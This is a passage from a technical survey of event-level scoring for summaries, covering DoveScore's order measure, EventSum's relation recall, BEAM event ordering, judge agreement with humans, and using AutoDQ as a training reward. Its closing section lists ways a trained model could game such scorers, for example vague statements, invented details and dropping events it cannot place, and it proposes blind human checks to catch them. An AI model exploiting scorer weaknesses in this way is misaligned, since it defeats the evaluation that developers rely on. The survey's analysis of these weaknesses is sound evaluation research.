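Despite these figures, o3 may have noticed some of the reversals, because a model gets no credit if it spots the faulty sentence but labels the error as, for instance, a wrong verb. The general models' percentages are also consistent with a sample of only about 30 reversed links. On six other benchmarks that test only whether a text is supported, GPT-5 averaged 85.9, slightly ahead of the better InFi-Checker at 83.7.

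Bai and colleagues trained the two InFi-Checkers, both small models, on errors made with the same methods as the test errors, which gives the models an advantage. Still, their results show that a model with only eight billion parameters can learn to recognise reversed links. For event-level scoring, this suggests asking the judge explicitly about order and cause, because a judge asked only whether the summary is accurate may not check them.

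### How DoveScore adds order

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues introduced with MontageLie, keeps the separate facts but adds a check on their order:

1. A language model splits the summary into *event facts*, which happen at some point in time, and *descriptive facts*, which don't depend on order.
2. The model checks each fact against the source.
3. It takes the event facts that passed and sorts them twice, once by their order according to the source and once by their order according to the summary.
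4. A program compares the two lists and calculates the score.

The comparison counts *inversions*, which are pairs of events that appear in opposite orders in the two lists. A list of n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

order score = 1 − inverted pairs ÷ all pairs

DoveScore = w × event score × order score + (1 − w) × descriptive score

The event score is the share of event facts that passed the check, the descriptive score is the share of descriptive facts that passed, and w is the share of all facts that are event facts.

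The order score is a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, the standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − inverted pairs) ÷ all pairs = 1 − 2 × inverted pairs ÷ all pairs

order score = (τ + 1) ÷ 2

Tau runs from −1, for a list in exactly the reverse order, to 1, for a perfect match. The order score rescales tau to run from 0 to 1, so random orders average 0.5.

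Zheng and colleagues check facts against the source, but the formula also works for checking them against a reference. The reference order of Maria's four matched events is dog, redundancy, pottery, move. The retold summary puts them in the order dog, pottery, move, redundancy. This inverts two of the six pairs (redundancy and pottery, redundancy and move), so tau is 1/3 and the order score is 2/3.

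The summary has five event facts, four of which match the reference, and one descriptive fact ("she likes Leeds"), which doesn't. The event score is 4/5, the descriptive score is 0, and w is 5/6:

DoveScore = 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3 + 1/6 × 0 = 0.44

If the events were in the right order, DoveScore would be 0.67, the same as plain precision. Misplaced events lower DoveScore, but without them it always equals precision, because w × event score is then the number of correct events divided by the total number of facts, and the second half of the formula adds the correct descriptive facts in the same way.

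### Where DoveScore falls short

On MontageLie, DoveScore averages 65.25 with GPT-4o-mini, almost 15 points more than FActScore with the same model. It scores only one point higher than having the model judge the whole text at once, but it also shows which facts failed and which events are out of order.

DoveScore does worst on the subtlest changes. It gets 69.06 on the easy versions but 57.87 on the extreme hard ones, where both whole-text judges in the table score slightly higher. The formula is partly responsible. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs, and an extreme hard version inverts only three to six of them, so its order score stays between 0.87 and 0.93. If the judge wrongly rejects one of the ten events in the correct summary, that summary's event score drops to 0.90, which can cancel out the whole penalty for a false order.

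Every pair also counts equally, however much its order matters to the story. If each swap inverted one pair, swapping the dog and the pottery course would lower the score of Maria's summary as much as swapping the redundancy and the move, though only the second swap would mislead readers about her career.

The sorter has to put all the events in a single order, even when the text doesn't state one. "She took in a dog and started a pottery course" might describe events from the same week. An evaluator could leave such pairs out of the count to avoid penalising either order. The sorter can also make mistakes. Zheng and colleagues had it arrange the whole list at once because comparing events in pairs would take more computation, and they describe the sorter as the part that most needs further research.

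DoveScore measures only precision, so a model can also raise its score by leaving out an event that it can't place. If Maria's retold summary leaves out the redundancy, it has three matches among five facts, all in the right order, and its DoveScore rises from 0.44 to 0.60. Adding ordinary recall doesn't quite solve this. Leaving out the misplaced redundancy lowers recall from 0.80 to 0.60, but the harmonic mean of DoveScore and recall still rises from 0.57 to 0.60. Scoring an omitted event above a misplaced one may be reasonable for a job history, but it is less so for a list of symptoms.

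### Wrong dates

A date can be wrong even if the order is right. DoveScore relies on its fact checker to catch such errors, so the result depends on how the splitter and judge treat dates. Suppose Maria's original summary, with its dates restored, wrongly dates two events, putting taking in a dog in May and starting pottery in March. If the judge requires the dates to agree, both events fail and F1 drops from 0.73 to 4/11, or 0.36. If it ignores dates, F1 stays at 0.73.

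It also stays high if the splitter puts each date in a separate fact from its event, as FActScore's software can. The reference contains both months, so the swap is not detected. Date F1, a common score for news timelines, has a similar limit because it measures whether a system selected the right key dates, not whether the right events appear under them.

A sensible rule is to accept a date that is less exact than the one in the reference but reject a date that conflicts with it. If the reference date is 10 April, "in April" is acceptable and "in May" is an error. The evaluator can then count missing dates separately from false ones.

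Some facts are true only on a particular date. *EventSum* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of heavy rain in the Chinese province of Hebei in 2023. News articles reported nine deaths as of 1 August and 29 as of 10 August. A summary that puts the death toll at nine, with no date, repeats an accurate report, but the figure is outdated. If the source is a set of articles, a judge could find support for either number.

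The date of a message often differs from the date of the event it describes. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that stores both. If someone writes on 20 January that they went to hospital "yesterday", the system records 20 January as the date of the message and 19 January as the date of the visit. It also links successive versions of a fact, such as a goal that the speaker later revises, and marks the current one.

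The system answers questions rather than scoring summaries, but reference writers could record events the same way. A judge could then tell that "she went to hospital on 20 January" gives the date of the message instead of the date of the event. For vaguer expressions such as "a few weeks ago", the reference would need a range of dates.

### Scoring relations as separate items

DoveScore treats order as a property of the whole list. EventSum, which evaluates summaries of Chinese news, instead writes out each relation between two events as a statement and checks whether the summary expresses it. Its full dataset covers 5,100 events such as floods, sports tournaments and criminal cases, with an average of 11.4 articles each. For the test set, annotators wrote the reference summaries and marked the smaller events within each story, along with 1,107 causal links between them. These links include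 causes, which are sufficient for an effect, and preconditions, which are necessary for it.

A language model added the temporal relations, but only where one event clearly came before another and the two were next to each other in time. The scores are:

causal recall = causal links in the reference that the summary entails ÷ all causal links in the reference

temporal recall = before-and-after relations in the reference that the summary entails ÷ all such relations in the reference

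A language model turns each relation into a sentence, such as "Maria lost her job before she started a pottery course". The judge, a small model trained to recognise entailment, then checks that sentence. Event recall works the same way, but with events instead of relations.

These are the results for five of the ten models that Zhu and colleagues tested:

| Model | ROUGE-L | Event recall | Causal recall | Temporal recall |
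|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.7 | 25.7 | 67.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 32.1 | 27.4 | 66.7 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 21.7 | 56.1 | 40.0 |
| GLM-4-9B, long-context version | 36.2 | 23.9 | 47.5 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3-Chinese-8B | 29.8 | 15.1 | 24.4 | 20.2 |

Models with similar event recall can differ much more in how well they recover the relations between events. Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4-9B are less than two points apart on event recall, but Claude leads by 20 points on causal recall and 25 on temporal recall. GLM-4-9B has the highest ROUGE-L score of all ten models, so a ranking by word overlap would place it above Claude.

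Causal recall is much higher than event recall, which is odd because a summary that states a causal link must also mention the two events. People who checked 50 of Claude's summaries found nearly the same gap (71.7% for causal recall against 24.2% for event recall), so the judge model isn't the main reason. Perhaps the event sentences contain more details that a summary has to reproduce. Whatever the reason, the columns are useful for comparing models but not for comparing one kind of recall with another.

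The judge may also fail to detect a reversed relation. Zhu and colleagues made its negative training examples by removing relevant sentences, changing details such as times, places and numbers, or substituting a similar text about something else. None of these methods simply swaps two events. The judge scored over 90% on test examples built in the same way, but that is little evidence of how it would handle Maria's retold summary.

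Even a perfect judge would miss part of the problem there. Maria's reference has five events and therefore four neighbouring pairs. The original summary expresses the order of all but the pair involving the dog's illness, so temporal recall is 3/4. In the retold summary, the redundancy no longer comes before the pottery course, so temporal recall falls to 2/4. But the more serious mistake, placing the redundancy after the move, isn't counted, because the pottery course comes between those events in the reference and they aren't a neighbouring pair. Causal recall doesn't change, because the summary still says that she moved for a new job.

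### Catching false causes

EventSum measures only recall, so adding a false relation does not lower a summary's score. For example, adding "She lost her job because she had started a pottery course" would leave all the reference relations in place. To catch this error, the scorer also needs to measure a form of precision by extracting the relations in the summary and checking them.

Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025), in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, describe a system that could help detect errors of cause. It extracts four kinds of relation (cause, enable, prevent and intend) from a claim and from the evidence, then compares them. If similar events have the same relation in both, the evidence supports the claim. A claim that daily exercise causes muscle fatigue, for example, contradicts evidence that daily exercise prevents it. A test that only matched events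 would miss this contradiction, because exercise and fatigue appear in both texts.

The comparison still depends on recognising events that are worded differently. In one example, match-fixing "ended" a sumo wrestler's career in the claim, while in the evidence he had to "retire". Rebboud and colleagues count anything with a similarity above 0.54 as similar. The two words alone scored only 0.24, but including the sentences around them raised the score to 0.67.

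Their system also follows chains of causes: if A causes B and B causes C, it counts A as a cause of C. This helps with summaries that skip a step, but it can also link events that are only distantly related. Maria's redundancy led her to look for work, which led to the job in Leeds and the move. The rule would therefore make the redundancy a cause of everything that later happened to her because she lived there.

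A simpler approach is for the splitter to keep each stated cause or sequence as a separate fact. Suppose it divides both R4 and G5 into "Maria moved to Leeds", "Maria found work in Leeds" and "Maria moved because she had found work". The reference then has seven units and the summary has eight. Six match, so F1 is 12/15, or 0.80. If the summary reverses the cause, the third unit no longer matches and F1 falls to 10/15, or 0.67. If the splitter left out that unit, F1 would be 10/13, or 0.77, whether or not the summary reversed the cause.

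The splitter should list only relations that the text states or clearly implies. A list of 36 events has 630 pairs, so true before-and-after statements could add a lot of the padding described earlier. Reporting relations separately from events, as EventSum does, keeps this padding out of event F1.

*Don't Scroll Back* (Min and Song, 2026) also treats missing relations as separate items, but for a different purpose. Its benchmark tests summaries of the most recent part of a long conversation, where a message may make sense only in light of earlier ones. For example, Maria might write "so I'm moving after all" weeks after mentioning a job offer. The annotation records what is missing, the earlier messages that supply it, and a statement that fills the gap, in this case that Maria is moving because of the job.

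A judge checks whether the system's memory contains the missing information, and then whether the summary expresses it. This separates a summariser that never had the reason from one that had it and left it out. However, the annotations record only one gap per message, which may be a missing cause, an unclear reference or a missing property. If a message has both an unclear "it" and a missing cause, the cause may go unrecorded. The language models that write the annotations can also overlook causes, although Min and Song keep an item only if a majority of three models agree on it.

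Stated relations are easier to check than implied ones. Maria's retold summary never says that she lost the Leeds job, but the reader infers it from the order of events. A splitter that lists only explicit causes will miss this error. Comparing the order of events can catch it, while relation items can catch a false "because" between events in the right order.

### Event-ordering tests in long conversations

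Some benchmarks test order directly by asking for an ordered list. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, which has 100 artificial conversations between a user and an AI assistant, ranging from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens. BEAM asks 20 questions about each conversation, two for each of ten abilities, including event ordering. For the other nine abilities, a judge model gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each point that the answer should contain. For event ordering, the benchmark's code matches the lines of the answer to the reference events and calculates a rescaled Kendall's tau-b, which allows for ties.

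A low score on this test may have little to do with order. In *Wontopos Tablet 2*, Kim (2026) reports on a commercial memory system that passed what it found to Claude Opus 5. On the million-token conversations, the combination scored 67.5% overall but only 23.6% on event ordering, by far its lowest result. If the rescaling is the usual (τ + 1)/2, tau was about −0.53, well below what a random order would give.

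Kim attributes this to a difference in unit size. The reference for one question listed ten broad topics, such as "translation API integration and error handling". The system answered with ten single events, including a question about making a program faster. Both lists were in chronological order, but the judge couldn't pair their items. The scorer then put the unpaired items at the bottom of the ranking, where they counted as errors of order. Kim works for the company that sells the system and so has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation is consistent with a score so far below chance.

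The choice of formula matters just as much. Kim at first scored event ordering like the other abilities, by averaging the judge's marks, and found that this raised the overall result by about four points. Event ordering makes up a tenth of the questions, so its score must have been about 40 points higher for the same answers. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 0.562 for event ordering on a sample of 30 BEAM questions, but this is also an average of marks, without tau, so it can't be compared with Kim's 23.6%.

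Matching can also make a correct order look wrong. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) reports that BEAM's released code accepts the first match it finds for each line of an answer, like the greedy scorer described earlier. With Maria's two dogs, this could pair the August adoption with the March event and make a correct list look out of order. The paper's own evaluation gives the judge both complete lists and asks for a one-to-one matching, which makes such mistakes less likely. Reporting the share of events that match separately from the order of the matched events is safer, because a failure to match is then less likely to be mistaken for an error in the sequence.

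As with LoCoMo's questions, a good result on BEAM doesn't establish that a system can summarise events. Tavakoli and colleagues also define event ordering as reconstructing the sequence in which information develops in the dialogue, which may differ from the order in which the events happened. If Maria first mentions in July that she took in a dog in March, the dog comes after any events from April to June that she had already mentioned.

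## Agreement with human judgement

People can check an event-level score at three levels. They can decide whether single facts match and compare their decisions with the judge's, rank several summaries of the same material, or rank the systems that wrote the summaries. A scorer can do well at one level and badly at another, so a claim that it agrees with people means little unless the level is given.

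### Kappa, rank correlation and averaging

For single facts, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person give the same label to 81% of facts. If each accepts half of the facts, they agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.81 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.62. If each accepts 79% of the facts, chance agreement rises to 67% and kappa falls to 0.43.

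Researchers often use Kendall's tau to compare rankings of summaries or systems. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means the two rankings put 75% of the pairs in the same order. Spearman's rho also runs from −1 to 1 but compares positions in the rankings instead of pairs.

Agreement on systems can be high while agreement on single summaries is low, because averaging reduces random error. Suppose system A's true F1 is five points higher than system B's, but each system's score on a single conversation varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 20 points. A then scores higher than B on a single conversation only 57% of the time, but its average over 100 conversations is higher 96% of the time.

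Averaging over many conversations doesn't remove a judge's bias towards one system's style. A judge that accepts vague events will still favour the vaguer system after 1,000 conversations. Including both a very weak system and a very good one also raises the correlation with human judgement, because any reasonable scorer can separate them.

### RoSE

RoSE is a dataset that Yixin Liu and colleagues published in 2023. Human annotators divided each reference summary into atomic content units, which are much the same as atomic facts, and then marked which units appeared in each system's summary. The share of units found is a form of event recall.

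The researchers then used these human scores to test automatic metrics, on single summaries and on whole systems. Annotators can more easily be consistent when marking units than when grading a whole summary, because each decision is small and they all work from the same list. But the list comes from the reference, so the human score doesn't measure whether the rest of a summary is true. Later studies replaced the human matcher with a language model, whose decisions also had to be checked.

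### Agreement on single facts

In one of the more careful checks, Sood and colleagues had two annotators independently label 741 facts from 30 meetings without seeing the judge's labels. The researchers aimed to sample equal numbers of facts that the judge had accepted and rejected, so that an annotator who accepted everything would not appear to agree with the judge.

The annotators also had detailed rules. If the reference says that a budget rose by 12%, a summary that mentions only a rise doesn't count as containing that fact. A proposal doesn't count as a decision, and "exactly 25 euros" is counted as wrong if the transcript has "around 25 euros".

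| | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, two annotators | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Kappa, judge and first annotator | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Kappa, judge and second annotator | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Facts accepted by the judge, rejected by both annotators | 18 | 34 | 32 |
| Facts rejected by the judge, accepted by both annotators | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The judge agrees with people on completeness (event recall) almost as well as they agree with each other. It does clearly worse on conciseness (close to event precision) and on faithfulness.

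The judge also errs mostly by accepting facts that the annotators reject. If it accepted about half of the 213 usable faithfulness facts, as the sampling intended, then both annotators rejected roughly 30% of the facts it accepted. The judge rated about 79% of this system's facts as faithful, and correcting for that error rate would lower the figure to around 55%. This is a rough estimate, because the sample doesn't reflect the real mix of meetings. The annotators also saw only part of each long transcript and had to reject any fact that depended on the missing part. Even so, the scores could be much too high.

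Sood and colleagues argue that comparisons between their systems are still valid because the same judge scored all of them. That holds if the judge is equally lenient towards every system, but the annotators checked only one system. The judge also rechecked the sampled facts one at a time, but it had produced the published scores in batches.

Zhou and colleagues tested their judge on 120 summaries from 20 models. Three graduate students matched key facts to summary sentences, and three others checked summary facts against the conversations. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.86 for matching and 0.63 for checking against the conversations. Deciding whether a long conversation supports a statement seems to be harder for people than finding the statement in a short summary.

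The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.958 on matching (an average of its F1 on matched and unmatched pairs), and GPT-4o scored 0.935. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.871 on faithfulness, and GPT-4o reached 0.774. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported facts that the judge accepts and the share of unsupported facts that it rejects.

The 0.871 is an average of the share of supported facts the judge accepts and the share of unsupported facts it rejects, and these two rates may differ widely. The judge gave all 28 models in the main study a faithfulness above 90%, which would hardly be possible if it rejected 13% of the supported facts. It more likely accepts nearly all supported facts but also accepts many unsupported ones. For example, a judge that accepts 98% of supported facts and rejects 76% of unsupported ones would average about 0.87.

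The human labels weren't fully independent of language models either. In difficult cases, the students could consult a platform with several models, and if they did, they had to read the judgements of at least three before deciding. This may have made the labels more accurate, but it may also have moved them closer to the judge's.

Sung and colleagues tested their judge, a small entailment model, on an older set of statements about telephone conversations. Given only the relevant excerpt, it accepted 88.4% of the entailed statements and rejected 63.6% of the others. Given the whole conversation, as in normal use, it accepted 92.2% of the entailed statements but rejected only 39.7% of the others. A longer text offers more chances of a false match, and the model often confused speakers or tenses.

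The dataset partly explains this, because some statements that an excerpt doesn't support are supported elsewhere in the conversation. A stricter threshold raised the rejection rate to 61.4% and lowered acceptance to 85.0%. Sung and colleagues kept the more lenient threshold because they considered it more important to recognise support. They used it to obtain their reported faithfulness scores above 90%.

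### Agreement on single summaries

Sung and colleagues also asked 12 people to rank summaries written by four language models for accuracy and informativeness, which produced 132 ranked pairs. Tau was 0.26 between their faithfulness score and the accuracy rankings, and 0.48 between their coverage score and the informativeness rankings. Both scores compare the summary with the source rather than a reference.

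The participants agreed with each other on only 60% of pairs, which limits how high these numbers can be. If each person independently picks the better summary with the same probability, 60% agreement implies that the probability is about 72%. Even a perfect scorer would then have a tau of only about 0.45 with one person's rankings. Given that limit, coverage does as well as could be expected.

Faithfulness scores agree less closely with human judgement. SummaC, an older entailment-based scorer, had a tau of 0.23 with the accuracy rankings, so splitting the summary into facts brought little improvement. Sung and colleagues conclude that their scores align with human judgement, but their data support this better for informativeness than for accuracy. They acknowledge that the sample was small and that participants found comparing summaries with long transcripts exceptionally demanding.

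### Agreement on systems

For video, Wang and colleagues compared AutoDQ's scores with the preferences of experienced annotators. They drew 300 clips at random from DREAM-1K, their set of 1,000 short clips with human descriptions. Annotators saw two descriptions of each clip without knowing which model had written them, and chose the better one or rated them equal.

| First and second model | AutoDQ F1 | Preferred first | Same | Preferred second |
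|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier-34B, PLLaVA-34B | 36.3, 28.2 | 71.7% | 8.0% | 20.3% |
| Tarsier-34B, GPT-4V | 36.3, 34.4 | 50.0% | 12.3% | 37.7% |
| Tarsier-34B, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.3, 36.2 | 28.0% | 37.3% | 34.7% |
| Tarsier2-7B, GPT-4o | 40.1, 39.2 | 23.2% | 58.4% | 18.4% |

AutoDQ and the annotators favour the same model in three of the four comparisons, and the largest gap in F1 occurs in the same comparison as the largest gap in preference. The exception is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the annotators preferred by 6.7 points although its F1 was 0.1 lower. This is little evidence against AutoDQ, because an F1 difference of 0.1 is effectively a tie. Gemini's lead in preference amounts to about 20 clips, and chance alone would produce a gap that large around one time in six.

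In each of the two closest comparisons, one model had higher precision and the other had higher recall. Gemini had higher recall than Tarsier-34B (34.8 to 32.4), and Tarsier2-7B had higher recall than GPT-4o (38.8 to 35.7). People slightly preferred the model with higher recall both times. F2, which gives omissions more weight than F1 does, would match the human order in all four comparisons. Two narrow results are too few to establish that viewers care more about omissions, but a developer could test this before choosing F1.

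The human results all put Tarsier2 ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the size of its lead is uncertain. *Tarsier2* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an advantage over GPT-4o of 8.6 points in the abstract and 7.8 in the introduction. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two figures are 24.9 and 12.3. An update to Tarsier2 may explain why both GPT-4o figures exceed the 4.8 points in the table, since its lead in F1 also grew, from 0.9 to 2.8 points. It wouldn't explain why the abstract and introduction disagree.

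For text, there is less evidence on whole systems. The human check of QFESum covered just two systems. Zhou and colleagues rescored 8,400 summaries from their 28 models with two other judges and got similar rankings. They also ran the original judge three times, and the rankings barely changed. The results therefore don't depend much on the choice of judge or on chance, but nobody ranked the 28 models by hand. Judges that share a weakness, such as accepting vague statements, would agree even when they were wrong.

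### Errors in the reference

These checks on matching all assume that the reference is correct. If it is wrong, even a perfect judge will produce a wrong score. Suppose R3 in the Maria example is a mistake, and she really began a sewing course. A summary that repeats the mistake keeps its F1 of 0.73, while one that correctly mentions sewing instead of pottery loses a match and drops to 0.55.

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors. They and trained annotators examined just over 20 random clips from each of eight video datasets, including DREAM-1K, and rated the descriptions from 1 to 5.

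DREAM-1K's human descriptions scored 4.7 for describing the movement of people and things, but only 2.3 for the subjects' appearance, 2.0 for camera work and 1.7 for the scene. The reviewers called a problem frequent if it affected more than 15% of the clips. Omissions and inaccurate details were frequent, while hallucinations were only occasional. One description called multicoloured hair green, and many left out plainly visible camera movements.

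AutoDQ extracts only actions and movements, so the high rating for motion is reassuring. Omitting a hair colour should barely lower a model's score. But if a model correctly describes the camera panning left and the scorer extracts this as an event, the model loses precision whenever the reference omits it.

Twenty clips are too few to estimate how often this happens. Cen and colleagues were also promoting their own dataset, which got a perfect 5.0 in every category. But they quote specific errors, which readers can check against the clips.

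Even an accurate reference reflects its writer's idea of what a summary should contain, and these ideas vary. Zhou and colleagues scored the human summaries in their source datasets and found that those of media interviews, which average fewer than 50 tokens, contain 17.7% of the key facts. Those of medical consultations are much longer, averaging 546 tokens in one dataset, and contain 81.8%.

If the human references contained only key facts, a model summary with all the key facts and nothing else would have perfect recall, but its precision against a typical interview reference would be about 0.18 and its F1 about 0.30. An equally good summary of a medical consultation would have an F1 of about 0.90. The reference writers had different instructions and summarized different kinds of conversation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writer.

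The Pyramid experiments isolated the effect of the writer by having several people summarise the same articles, and showed that one person's summary was an unreliable basis for ranking. Where a meeting has several sets of minutes, Sood and colleagues score a summary against each and keep the best result. This avoids penalising a summary for differing from one minute-taker's version, but it also raises scores relative to those for meetings with only one set.

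For training, they instead chose the set of minutes that overlapped most with the others, which was the longest set in 68 of 70 meetings. Scoring against the longest reference would tend to raise precision, because more of the generated facts would have a match, and lower recall, because there would be more reference facts to cover.

### AutoDQ as a training reward

A score that ranks finished systems well may still be a poor training target, because training can shift a model's writing toward whatever the scorer rewards. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, a study of micro-dramas, fast-moving video episodes of one to three minutes.

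Their model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, first writes a description of the video, then reasons about it, and finally answers a question or summarises the episode. The basic version of the training rewards only the final answer. The other versions also reward the description for how well it matches a reference written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of these description rewards is AutoDQ. Another, from VideoCap-R1, compares subjects, attributes and actions by the similarity of their embeddings.

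The third, SAGA, is the researchers' own. It converts each description into a graph that links events to the characters, objects and places involved. One part of the reward is an F1 over these links, with one-to-one matching, and the other is an F1 over pairs of events in the right order.

| Reward for the description | Open questions correct | Summary, rated by DeepSeek-V3.2 | Summary, rated by GPT-5-mini |
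|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 5.22 | 5.97 |
| AutoDQ | 34.5% | 5.15 | 5.83 |
| VideoCap-R1 | 36.3% | 5.40 | 6.23 |
| SAGA | 40.0% | 5.74 | 6.41 |

The summary ratings are out of 10. AutoDQ did slightly worse on all three measures than having no reward for the description, but the gap on open questions is only about two questions out of 513, so there is little reason to think it did harm.

SAGA also calculates F1 over matched items, so the results don't rule out event-level rewards in general. The choice of which items to count may be what matters. When the part for event order was removed, accuracy on open questions fell from 40.0% to 35.9%, and when the part for links was removed, it fell to 36.7%. AutoDQ has no separate check on order, and its judge assesses each event as a whole, so it might accept an event with the wrong character. SAGA's matching rules prevent confusions such as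 "John" with "John's mother".

Other explanations are possible. Qin and colleagues designed SAGA and ran the competing methods themselves. Language models rated the answers and summaries, and one of them scored the summaries from the version that rewarded only event order slightly higher (6.50 to 6.41). The reward also applied to the description rather than the summary, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a model were rewarded directly for the event F1 of its summaries.

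Yuan and colleagues used AutoDQ more indirectly, to filter training data for Tarsier2. The model described each video twice, once from the original and once from a damaged copy with clips swapped, reversed or removed. They then trained it to prefer the first description, keeping a pair only if that description scored at least as well as the second on both precision and recall, and better by a set margin overall.

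Most of the difference between the descriptions comes from the damage to the video, so the model has less opportunity to exploit the scorer's quirks. However, Yuan and colleagues used AutoDQ both to help choose the training data and to measure Tarsier2's progress on DREAM-1K, which they report as F1. The human comparisons are therefore better evidence that the descriptions improved.

### Weaknesses that a model could exploit

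Neither study reports a model that learned to cheat AutoDQ, but researchers have observed several weaknesses in event-level scoring that a model could learn to exploit during training.

The best-documented judging error is leniency towards vague or unsupported statements, which appears in Sood and colleagues' annotations and in the human check of QFESum. GPT-4o wrote vaguer summaries of Sung and colleagues' error-filled transcripts without being trained to, and those summaries kept their high faithfulness scores. A model trained on precision or faithfulness alone might learn to write vaguely all the time. Adding recall should discourage this, but only if the judge requires details when it checks recall.

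A second weakness follows from a rule in Sood and colleagues' annotation guidelines. For conciseness, a fact still counts if it is more specific than the reference on a point the reference makes. If the reference says that Maria moved to Leeds in June, "Maria moved to Leeds on 3 June" would count even if the day is invented, and only the separate faithfulness score can detect the error.

Other forms of cheating are only predictions from how the scores work. They include three described earlier: repeating safe events under two-way entailment, leaving out true details that the reference lacks, and ignoring the order of events. A model could also learn the reference writers' habits, including their mistakes.

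A developer can check for all of these by having people compare summaries from before and after training, without telling them which is which. If F1 rises but the readers don't prefer the new summaries, the model has probably learned what the scorer rewards rather than how to summarize better.
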